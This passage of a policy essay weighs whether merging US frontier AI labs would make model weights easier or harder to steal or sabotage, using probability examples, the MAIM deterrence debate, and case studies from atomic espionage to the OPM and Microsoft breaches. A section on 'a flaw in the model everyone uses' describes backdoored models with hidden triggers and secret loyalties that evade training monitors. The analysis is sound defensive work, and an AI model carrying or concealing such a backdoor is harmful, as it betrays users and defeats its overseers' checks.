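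Competition makes strict security harder for separate labs. When Brundage wrote the essay, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main race to build general-purpose models. A company could not have sustained a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a rival. A merged project would have no domestic rival to overtake it, so it could more easily accept the delay, unless the government had created it to beat China.

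Separate companies also compartmentalize the work, though imperfectly. A merged project that divided its work into compartments would restore some of the separation that the merger had removed.

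## Does consolidation make sabotage easier?

Sabotage, unlike theft, may leave the owner without a working model. The best protection against sabotage is another copy in another place, but that copy also makes theft easier. Adding holders makes the work more likely to continue, since only one of them has to survive, but harder to keep secret, since all of them have to resist theft.

If an attacker has a 25% chance of disabling each site, independent of the others, the chance of losing all n sites is 0.25^n, which is 25% for one site and 1.6% for three. If a thief has the same 25% chance of copying the weights at each site, adding sites raises the risk of theft while lowering the risk of losing every site.

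| Sites holding the weights | Chance that all are disabled | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6% | 44% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 76% |

Splitting the work across more sites does not reduce the average damage. An attacker with these odds disables a quarter of total capacity on average, whether it is in one building or three. Using three sites makes small losses more common, with a 58% chance that at least one site is out of action, but it makes a complete stop rare.

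### Several sites, one owner

The three sites could belong to three labs or to one merged project, so merging doesn't create a physical single point of failure unless the project moves everything to one place. But if the same administrators and software run all three sites, one attack might disable them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance of that, while each site's total risk stays at 25%. The chance of losing all three, whether to one attack or to separate ones, is then about 10%, more than six times as high as for independent sites. Separate labs share weaknesses too, but if the chance of one attack disabling all three were only 2%, the total chance of losing all three would be 3.3%.

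Pooling the labs' chips could make sabotage easier. If the project spreads one training run over three campuses and the run needs all of them, an attacker can interrupt it by disabling any one. The chance of such an interruption is 58%, more than twice the chance for a run at a single site. The connections between the campuses are also exposed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that intelligence specialists thought these links too vulnerable for a cluster spread over several states to be viable, even with dedicated lines. The project could train at one site and keep the others in reserve, but it would then give up much of the computing power that justified the merger.

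Spare copies of the weights also raise the risk of theft. In the table, a second site lowers the risk of total loss by 19 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by the same amount. A third lowers the risk of total loss by only 5 points and raises the risk of theft by 14.

A backup can be safer than a working copy because nobody has to run it, so it can sit encrypted in a vault with no network connection. If a thief had a 2% chance of getting it, adding the vault to a single site would raise the risk of theft from 25% to 26.5%. Even if the vault were as easy to destroy as the site, the risk of losing every copy would fall from 25% to 6%. Separate labs and a merged project can both protect their weights from loss this way with little added risk of theft, but a vault does not replace the data centre that runs the model.

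### Cheap attacks on expensive buildings

Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote their report for the firm Gladstone AI after interviewing more than 100 specialists. In November 2024 they visited a data centre with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator estimated that a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000, assuming the attacker had the necessary parts. The site's head of security thought recovery would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris conclude that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. They add that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of this attack, but their team also found other critical weaknesses.

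A crime syndicate on RAND's scale could easily afford $30,000, so cost alone would not limit such attacks to states. The skill required might, since the estimate came from someone with years of experience in this kind of operation. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the sources are anonymous and the authors redacted the methods. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, repeats the findings to argue for much stronger protection but does not test them independently. Still, the recovery time came from the person responsible for the site's security, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

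Repairs could also take longer than that. Many critical components have waiting lists of several years, and Chinese companies make many of them, including some that no company elsewhere makes. Harris and Harris expect delivery times to lengthen as China quietly diverts parts to its own data centres, and they warn that some components could arrive already altered for spying or sabotage. The government could use special powers to move a damaged site up the queue, whether it belonged to a merged project or a private lab.

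Adding sites makes sabotage harder to disguise. A single failure may pass for an accident, but three data centres failing in the same week look like an attack. This matters because Harris and Harris do not think anyone can build an impenetrable data centre. They want security good enough for the victim to identify the attacker, who would then have to fear retaliation. Adding sites does not make sabotage too expensive for a state, since three attacks at $30,000 each would still cost only $90,000.

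### Why a rival might strike first

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives a strategic reason to expect sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate it in reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, could develop weapons its rivals could not match, perhaps even ones that defeated nuclear deterrence. The rivals could not rely on promises of restraint, so they would try to disable the project before it succeeded, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to strikes on data centres. If each side knows the other can do this, neither can count on winning a race for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured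 destruction.

By this logic, a merged national project would be an obvious target, because it would look like a bid for dominance and could not be hidden. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its energy use would reveal it. They think a site of 3 to 5 gigawatts is feasible, which would need as much power as two or three million American homes. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that centralising could also provoke China to slow American development by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips.

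Merging may affect the risk of sabotage less than this suggests. Harris and Harris think sabotage is just as likely if private companies keep developing frontier AI alone. Hendrycks and Khoja think the clearest trigger for an attack is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. A private lab could start that as easily as a government could.

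A merger would still change how much time a saboteur gains. By Epoch AI's scores for early August, disabling Anthropic would have set the best American model back by less than a month, because OpenAI's best released model was that close behind. China would have had to disable both companies to set it back by nearly seven months. If a merged project trained its models at one site, a single successful attack could gain China six months or more. A rival that wants to catch up would therefore have more reason to attack the merged project than any one of several labs.

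An attacker could also combine sabotage with theft. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then covertly sabotage the lab's further work. If the thief disabled a merged project's data centre, the project could not regain its lead by building a better model. If there were several labs, the thief would have to disable the others as well.

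### Would sabotage do more than cause delay?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would slow a determined country without stopping it. Developers who discover interference with a training run can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. In war games about an AI race, the American and Chinese teams have commonly sabotaged each other's projects. The essay's author has not yet seen this halt AI development, though the sample is small.

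MIRI also points out that AI hardware is difficult to disable when it is spread out, varied, and held by different organisations. A merger would put all the hardware under one organisation, and the project would lose the variety too if it standardised its equipment. MIRI was not writing about consolidation, but this is probably the most direct argument that merging would help saboteurs.

Other critics doubt that rivals would know when to attack, or dare to. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI improves too gradually for any one step to justify an attack, and that outsiders may be unable to judge how far a project has progressed. A country could also rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. An attacker would risk severe retaliation, since the US government's 2018 nuclear review allowed for a nuclear strike in response to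 a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody has defined exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. They expect automated research to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Threats could also steer a country away from the riskiest methods and make it divert money from research to protection.

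These replies do little to weaken MIRI's point about delay, and delay alone could defeat the purpose of a merger. If the aim is to be several months ahead of China, an attack that delays the project by six months could erase that lead.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the US had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25% that this dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. Leaving out whether Washington backs down gives 42%, which matters more to the people guarding the data centres. These are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney does not estimate how a merger would change them.

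Better security is a main reason for merging, but a merged project that prevented theft would make sabotage more attractive to rivals. Delaney notes that China may see no need to disable American projects while it can keep up by stealing their weights. If the merged project could also withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten it only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as a dangerously unstable situation.

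Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney says that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. A commenter defending the original paper under Wildeford and Delaney's post suggested that states might even agree to centralise their computing power so that each could still disable the other's. Consolidation would then be meant to make sabotage easier. But an intruder who can wipe a server can often copy what is on it, so a project left open to sabotage would probably be open to theft as well.

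### A flaw in the model everyone uses

Some sabotage does damage without stopping the work. An attacker might tamper with a model during training so that it behaves normally until a certain trigger appears, then leaks data or gives bad advice. Harris and Harris warn that attackers could work through the outside software and coding assistants that labs rely on.

With one project, a hidden flaw reaches every user. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of containing one. If three labs serve equal shares of the users, the average share affected is still 10%, but the chance that every user has a corrupted model falls from 10% to 0.1%. Users with a lot at stake can also compare the models' answers. If a ministry asked all three models the same question and followed the majority, the chance that at least two were corrupted would be 2.8%. These figures assume the flaws are independent, which they would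 not be if they came from open-source code all three labs used.

A flaw in a merged project's model might also stay hidden for longer. Hadshar and Davidson consider secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group without telling its users. They think this would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent people would have the expertise to expose it. If each independent expert team had a 30% chance of finding the flaw, one team would miss it 70% of the time, and three teams would all miss it 34% of the time.

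The advantage of having several labs is probably smaller than it appears. Rival labs can test one another's released models but cannot inspect the weights or the training data. A merged project could employ several testing teams or invite outside testers, though all of them would need its permission to examine the models.

MIRI thinks developers would plausibly notice interference, because they track a model's performance closely during its main training. This monitoring should catch damage that makes the model worse, but it could miss a flaw that leaves the scores unchanged. Developers can return to a clean version only if they know when the tampering began, and by the time they find out, the corrupted model may have helped to build its successor. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was already writing as much as half of their lab's code in February 2025.

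Delaney points out that China could plant hidden code in American models or merely claim to have done so, and that either might stop the US from trusting them for sensitive work. With several labs, the armed forces could switch to another company's model while investigators checked the suspect one. A merged project could keep a second model in reserve, trained by a separate team on separate machines, but that would use up some of the computing power the merger had pooled and add another set of weights to guard.

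## What have earlier concentrated and dispersed secrets shown?

The estimates so far rest mostly on models and expert guesses, but past attacks on other valuable secrets provide a rough check. Five cases cover much of the range from one holder to many: the Manhattan Project, the US government's background-check files, a Microsoft signing key, Covid-19 vaccines and the F-35 fighter. For each, we can ask how concentrated the secret was, who attacked it, what one breach gave them, and whether a different arrangement would have limited the loss.

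### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the project people most often cite as a model for merging AI labs, was spread across several sites. The Americans enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State and designed the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico, while British and Canadian partners ran their own laboratories.

About 200,000 people worked on the atomic bomb project in the three countries, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a congressional report on the damage. Each person learned only what the job required, and many never knew they were working on a bomb. Only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information.

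Aschenbrenner would move a core team of a few hundred people to a secure site. Cutting the number of people who matter from 200,000 to a few hundred rules out most potential spies, but it doesn't make a spy unlikely. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one would be 95%. Vetting that lowered the individual chance to 0.1% would bring that down to 26%.

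Soviet intelligence got sources on both sides of the line between insiders and ordinary staff.

| Spy | Work | What Moscow got | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in New York and at Los Alamos | Bomb design, the main uranium enrichment process, early hydrogen bomb ideas | Detailed knowledge of plutonium production |
| Theodore Hall | Young physicist at Los Alamos | A report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of the implosion bomb | Unclear |
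| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Sketches of moulds for the explosive lenses, a diagram of the bomb, names of possible recruits | The mathematics behind the lenses |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety specialist at Oak Ridge and in Dayton, Ohio | Plant layouts, methods for making plutonium and polonium | Work at Los Alamos, where he was never posted |

Compartmentalization limited Fuchs the least. Before Los Alamos, he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, and was one of three Britons with complete access to that research. He could therefore betray secrets from two of the three main American sites. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) says that nobody understood the implosion bomb better than Fuchs, who had done much of the work on it. The project could not have kept the design from him without giving up his help.

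They worked better against Greenglass, who did not realise what he was making until his wife told him. She had heard it from Soviet agents who wanted to recruit him. He then learned far more than his duties required, but he could not supply a formula for the lenses when a Soviet official asked for one. The courier Harry Gold collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip west. Afterwards, his Soviet superior sent him back to Fuchs and told him not to bother with Greenglass.

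Koval, an officer of Soviet military intelligence, had a job at Oak Ridge that cut across compartments. He measured workers' exposure to radiation, which required a top-secret clearance and access to the whole complex. According to CIA's *Sleeper Agent* (2021), a review of Ann Hagedorn's biography of Koval, he received no more than a cursory background check. An AI project has similar jobs, such as running the network or inspecting the machines, and the people who do them may see more than most researchers.

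Historians did not confirm another Los Alamos spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, until 2019. He probably knew a good deal about the bomb's firing circuit, but Carr and McGehee write that he had a limited view of the project as a whole.

### How the spies confirmed one another

Several partial sources can be worth more together than separately, because the recipient can compare them. In 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible, but Soviet leaders did nothing with it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian David Holloway attributes this to the German advance on Moscow and to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, who suspected a trap because the agent's material was too good.

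A second, independent source can help analysts tell genuine reports from planted ones. Suppose they think a report is equally likely to be genuine or planted, and the second source would agree with 90% of genuine reports and 10% of planted ones. If the second source agrees, the chance that the report is genuine rises from 50% to 90%. Koval's reports helped Moscow check those of other spies in this way, and the Joint Committee thought Greenglass had been useful mainly for confirming what Fuchs said.

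Using several sources also protected the attackers. Gold's confession helped expose Greenglass but not Hall, who had a different courier. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that this left the FBI without a clean case against Hall, whom it never charged.

A spy agency can confirm a secret from a single project by comparing accounts from several people who know it, though compartments reduce how much their knowledge overlaps. Separate labs can also provide confirmation when they have discovered the same method independently.

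### What the theft was worth

The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Greenglass and two scientists from the Anglo-Canadian programme, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It assumed that Pontecorvo had spied before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, though he may not have. It also did not know about Hall, Koval or Seborer.

The Soviets' savings came partly from avoiding American mistakes. The United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, before finding that gaseous diffusion was far superior. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, the historian John Earl Haynes says the Soviets avoided all the Americans' dead ends and needed only a fraction of the time, money and manpower.

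The manpower figures suggest otherwise. Official records cited by Holloway show that more than 600,000 people were involved in the Soviet programme in 1951, while the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 at its peak, according to AI Frontiers. About half of the Soviet total mined or prospected for uranium, but the rest still outnumbered the Americans by more than two to one. The comparison is imperfect because by 1951 the Soviets had already tested a bomb and were expanding. Even so, Holloway says that they, like the Americans, pursued every path. Wellerstein thinks it is hard to say how much time the spies saved, because the Soviets did not entirely trust the stolen work and redid all of it.

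Some of what Fuchs passed on was wrong, because his information about the hydrogen bomb came from an early American design that could not work. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* explains that Soviet scientists tried until early 1954 to build a practical weapon along those lines. Fuchs had also told them about radiation implosion, which was central to the design that eventually succeeded, but in the late 1940s neither side understood its importance. A spy who copies a project's plans also copies its errors, and cannot always tell which parts are wrong.

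### Would separate bomb projects have lost less?

Fuchs would not have reached Los Alamos if Britain and the United States had kept their programmes apart. Britain had assured the Americans in writing that Fuchs, May and Pontecorvo were loyal, and the Americans relied on Britain's vetting instead of making their own inquiries.

Keeping the British and American programmes separate would not have kept the secret safe, though, because the report that reached Moscow in 1941 came from Britain's own programme, before the two countries had joined forces. American scientists also agreed almost unanimously that they could not build the bomb in the time available without their British and Canadian colleagues.

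Better vetting might have done more. AI Frontiers writes that the FBI rigorously checked everyone on the project, but the Joint Committee says the army handled security by itself during the war and the FBI began investigating atomic workers only in 1947. The army was quickly hiring tens of thousands of people and looking for German and Japanese agents as well as Soviet ones. A government that merged AI labs to win a race would face the same pressure to hire people before vetting them.

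A consolidated AI project would struggle to check many of its best candidates. Investigators could not look into the early lives of Fuchs and Pontecorvo, who had grown up in Germany and Italy. By some measures, nearly half of today's top AI researchers come from China, where American investigators would have similar trouble. But a rule against foreigners would have missed Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer, who were all born in the United States.

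### Background files on 21.5 million people

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages employment for the US government, and in the 2010s it ran background checks for most federal agencies, as The Hans India (2016) reported. Its files covered applicants' homes, jobs, relatives, friends, health, debts and criminal records. They could have been exceptionally useful to a foreign spy agency looking for people to recruit or blackmail.

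In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that intruders had stolen records on 21.5 million people. OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* divides them into 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses or partners. About 5.6 million of the records included fingerprints, which people can't change. In a related theft, intruders took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees. Most of these employees were also among the 21.5 million, so the two thefts together affected about 22.1 million people.

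Many blamed the Chinese government, according to CBS News. Investigators found signs of two groups of intruders, or one group working in two waves. Dark Reading's *OPM Breach* reports that OPM expelled the first in May 2014 without noticing the second, which took the background files by early August and the fingerprints the following March. OPM kept such poor logs that the country will never know for certain everything the intruders took, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

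The argument for merging AI labs assumes that a single project would be better defended than any of the labs it replaced, but the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) collected personnel files without building defences to match. The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016) reported that OPM's security budget was a small fraction of what other agencies spent. The House Oversight Committee majority staff's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated warnings from their inspector general.

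In the contest model, the effect of consolidation depends on how much defence the combined store gets. Suppose three agencies hold different files, each with 3 units of defence, and an attacker divides 3 units evenly among them. Each agency has a 25% chance of losing its files, so the attacker gets a quarter of the files on average. If the agencies move all the files into one store and give it all 9 units, the average loss is still a quarter. If the store has only the 3 units that one agency had, the average loss doubles to half, and an attacker who succeeds takes every file.

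Leaving the files with each agency would have limited what one intruder could take, but we don't know whether the agencies would have guarded them better than OPM did. OPM kept the stolen personnel records in a data centre that the Interior Department ran as a shared service, according to the House Oversight Committee.

Keeping fewer old files online might have helped more than either concentrating or dispersing them. OPM warned that the theft had very probably affected anyone who had undergone a background check since 2000. If the files had been spread evenly over those 15 years and OPM had kept only the latest three years online, the intruders would have taken about 4 million people's records instead of 21.5 million.

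### One key, 22 organisations

In spring 2023, a group of hackers read the email of officials at the US State and Commerce Departments, a member of Congress and people at many other organisations. These organisations had separate staff, offices and security teams, but all used Microsoft's email service.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traces the attack to a stolen key and a flaw in Microsoft's software. When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a digital token that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China, had stolen a signing key dating from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but the flaw let it work for business and government accounts too. The group could therefore open essentially any Exchange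 Online account in the world.

The group used the key selectively, against 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Without the key, the group would have needed a separate way into each organisation. This is an extreme case of correlated failure, because the victims' own defences hardly mattered.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process was linked to a major outage. It had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so the attack might have failed against a different provider.

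Both sides of the consolidation debate could cite the response to this intrusion. The State Department, a customer, noticed it before Microsoft did. Its security team had written a rule to detect unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which was possible only because the department paid for a premium licence with fuller logs. Having many independent customers gave the defenders more chances to notice the theft. But Microsoft could then shut the hackers out everywhere at once, whereas 22 separate email systems would each have needed their own repair. Microsoft believed it had shut them out by 27 June, less than two weeks after State's first alert.

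If the organisations had run their own email, one stolen key could not have exposed them all, but Storm-0558 might still have breached them. Analysts link the group to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, so it can evidently attack many targets separately. They also link it to the 2011 theft of secret keys from the security company RSA, whose login devices had tens of millions of users, so it has been looking for shared weak points for years. A narrower change, such as using keys that expire quickly and work for only a few customers, would have kept most of the convenience of a shared service and limited the damage from a stolen key.

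The same review describes how an acquisition can bring an intruder into the buyer's network. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company, in 2020. It believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, and in 2021 the hackers used the device to enter Microsoft's network, where they looked for information on how the company managed identities. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the key but has found no specific evidence that it did. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the group had got the key.

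Merging AI labs would carry the same risk. If each of three labs had a 10% chance of having an undetected intruder, the merged network would have a 27% chance of inheriting at least one, who might then be able to reach the work of all three. The new owner would have to inspect every machine before connecting it, and may not want to take the time if the project is in a hurry.

### Vaccine developers under attack

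Covid-19 vaccine research was a dispersed secret. In 2020 many organisations were developing vaccines with different methods, and Britain alone had two leading programmes, at Oxford University and Imperial College London, as the Guernsey Press' *Russian hackers targeting Covid-19 researchers, UK security agency warns* (2020) noted.

Spies could target several vaccine developers at once. In July 2020 the NCSC's *Advisory* (2020) warned that the group APT29, also known as Cozy Bear, had been targeting various vaccine organisations in Britain, Canada and the United States all year. The British and Canadian agencies judged that the group was almost certainly part of Russian intelligence, and the American NSA agreed. A Kremlin spokesman denied Russian involvement, according to Chemistry World. Two months earlier, American agencies had accused Chinese hackers of targeting vaccine research too,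 according to the Washington Examiner's *UK says Russian hackers attacked COVID-19 vaccine research firms*.

APT29 used the same custom malware, WellMess and WellMail, against organisations in several countries, so each additional target would have taken little extra work to attack.

The public record does not show how much the hackers got. Officials suggested that the attacks had not been hugely successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*. So we can't tell whether the developers defended the dispersed secret well, the hackers failed for other reasons, or their successes went undetected.

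A merged vaccine programme would have given APT29 fewer organisations to target, but it would also have put the results of every approach, including failed trials, in one organisation. In the summer of 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, so there was a strong medical reason to pursue several regardless of the effect on security. A merged programme could have pursued them all, but it would have needed most of the same scientists and laboratories, and APT29 could still have sent them its malicious software.

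The NSA said the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine, not to sabotage anyone else's. Stopping all vaccine development would have required disabling every promising programme.

### The F-35 and its suppliers

The F-35 fighter programme has one lead contractor, Lockheed Martin, but companies in several countries design and build its parts. Each company needs some of the technical data, so the programme's attack surface includes all of their networks.

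In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics, apparently by getting into contractors' systems. Former officials thought the attack came from China, which denied responsibility. Lockheed Martin said it knew of no breach of classified information. According to the newspaper, the intruders did not reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers not connected to the internet.

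In 2017, an official of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, revealed a smaller breach. Someone had stolen about 30 gigabytes of defence data, some of it about the F-35, from a small engineering firm. The firm was several steps down the chain of subcontractors and had one person looking after its computers. None of the data was classified, but it could have been useful to a country that wanted to copy or counter the aircraft.

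If a project shares a document with ten suppliers, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, however well the project guards its main site. Sharing it with five suppliers lowers the chance to 23%. A merged AI project could likewise limit what it gave each supplier.

Three rival fighters would each have had some suppliers of their own and would probably have shared others. A breach at a supplier to only one fighter would have revealed less about the whole fleet, but a spy would have had more small firms to choose from. In the 2009 case, isolating the most sensitive data seems to have mattered more than the number of programmes.

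### The limits of these comparisons

These cases are far from a random sample, because we know only about attacks that somebody detected and then made public. If only two of 50 concentrated projects had leaked, those two would still be the ones we read about. We can learn from the cases how secrets get out but not how often, so we cannot use them to judge whether one project or several would have the lower chance of a breach.

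The people guarding a secret may not know that it has been stolen. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes the Manhattan Project's 1944 internal history, which credited prompt action with keeping spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was already at Los Alamos that year. Wellerstein points out that the project's security force caught no spies there, although it read mail and listened to telephone calls. Russia did not publicly name another Soviet spy, George Koval, until 2007, as Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* recounts. An AI lab that knows of no thefts could also have lost secrets without realizing it.

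Stolen model weights would also be much easier to use than the secrets of the atomic bomb. The Soviets had a detailed description of the American weapon in 1945 but did not test their own until 29 August 1949, according to *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025). They first had to find uranium and build an industry to process it, and in August 1945 they did not know where they would get it. AI Frontiers notes that copying weights would be trivial for anyone with unrestricted access to them, and a thief with enough chips could have the model running soon afterwards.

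Of the five cases, the OPM files are most like model weights. The thieves could copy them in bulk and read them immediately, whereas using the vaccine data would have required laboratories and factories, and using the F-35 designs would have required an aircraft industry. The OPM thieves still needed people to work out whom to approach and how, while a stolen model could itself do much of the work needed to exploit it.

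A thief can also test stolen weights by running them, whereas Beria had to wonder whether his spies were sending him fakes. The thief therefore needs less confirmation from other sources, although running a model might not reveal a flaw that the defender had planted.

Unless it stopped selling access, a consolidated AI project would also differ from Los Alamos in having to answer questions from millions of people while hiding how its models worked. Gibbons, who criticises the use of nuclear analogies for AI, quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful, general-purpose capability to the public.

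The atomic spies are a better guide to the theft of algorithmic insights, because people can carry these in their heads too, and using them also takes experts. Holloway argues that Soviet physicists could use the stolen information because they already understood the field, and that they could have built a bomb without it, though more slowly. Chinese AI developers are in a similar position today, with leading models only months behind the American ones.

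## Can several labs get the same protection without merging?

In the contest example, merging three labs lowered the chance of theft only from 27% to 25% when each lab already had a full copy of the defence. Labs today lack that much protection, partly because a company spends more on strong security than it gets back.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives two reasons for this. A company bears only a fraction of the harm from an attack. For example, if a foreign state hid a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company would lose no profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget and called the result a "tragedy of the commons".

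Carelessness at one lab can also make precautions at another less worthwhile. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, use airlines as an example. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that screens nothing.

A thief who can't rob one lab may get a similar model from another. Suppose there are two labs, and each loses 1,000 units if a thief gets a model as good as its own. An unprotected lab has a 20% chance of being robbed, and protection costs 185 units and removes that risk. If a thief robs one lab, there is a 50% chance that the stolen model is close enough to the other lab's that the other lab loses 1,000 units too. An unprotected rival therefore adds a 10% risk. Each lab can lose the 1,000 units only once, because a second copy gives the thief nothing new.

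The table uses Kunreuther and Heal's figures to show the expected cost to each lab.

| | Lab B protects its model | Lab B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A protects its model | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| Lab A does not | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If B protects its model, protecting its own costs A 185, while leaving it unprotected costs 200, so A does best to protect it. If B does not, protection is worth only 180 to A, because 10% of the time A would lose the 1,000 through B's carelessness anyway. A then saves 5 units by leaving its model unprotected too. Both labs would be better off if both protected their models, but each has a reason to do so only if it expects the other to.

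The incentive is weaker when labs are more alike. If every theft from B hurt A just as much, protection would be worth only 160 to A while B was careless. The incentive also weakens as the number of labs grows. A stolen model can hurt every rival, as one infected computer can infect a whole network, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. With five labs, protection would be worth only 131 to a lab whose four rivals were all careless.

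Kunreuther and Heal point out an opposite effect, in which a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to other houses. If a thief picks one of three labs at random and one becomes too hard to rob, the risk to each of the others rises from a third to a half, which gives them more reason to protect themselves. But a thief who would settle for any lab's model can still get one until every lab is secure.

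### What would a merger fix?

A company that owned both labs would account for the harm each could do to the other. Leaving both unprotected would cost it 560 units in total, so it would pay up to 280 per lab for protection. It would therefore buy protection at 185, even though a separate lab with a careless rival would not.

The merged company would still have little reason to consider harm to the public. Suppose each theft also does 4,000 units of harm to people outside the industry, and protection costs 600 per lab. Protecting a lab would then prevent 800 units of expected public harm, but the company would not pay for the protection. A government project would have more reason to pay, though the theft of OPM's files shows that public ownership does not guarantee adequate spending.

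Underspending can also persist inside a single organisation. Kunreuther and Heal mention the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which went bankrupt largely because of its Houston branch, and Barings, a bank that one trader in Singapore destroyed. A division that expects others to take risks has less reason to be careful, so a merged AI project would still need a way to make every team follow the rules.

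A regulator could change the labs' incentives without merging them. In the example, a fine of just over 5 units would make protection the better choice even for a lab with a careless rival. The regulator might need to apply the fine to only one lab, because the other would then want to protect itself too. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when one participant can lead the rest to follow in this way if the participants differ. But if protection cost 600, the fine would have to exceed 420 and apply to both labs.

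Making a careless lab pay for its rival's losses would also help, because each lab would then spend up to 300 on protection. But somebody would have to prove where the thief got the model. Kunreuther and Heal note that forensic experts needed many months to trace the bag that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. A lab might not even know that a thief had copied its weights.

### Rules, intelligence and research

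Separate labs could copy several parts of a merger.

| Measure | What it copies from a merger | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Binding security standards | One set of rules | Staff, systems and sites |
| Government intelligence and vetting | Closer access to the state's knowledge | Each lab's own security team |
| Shared research | Paying once to develop a new defence | Installing and running it |
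| Shared secure data centres | One set of buildings and guards | Models, researchers and encryption keys |

US federal policy has so far relied mainly on cooperation. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an executive order in June set up voluntary national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before a model's release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the resulting tests concern what models can do to others, rather than how well labs protect the models. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) described the policy as licensing in all but name. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

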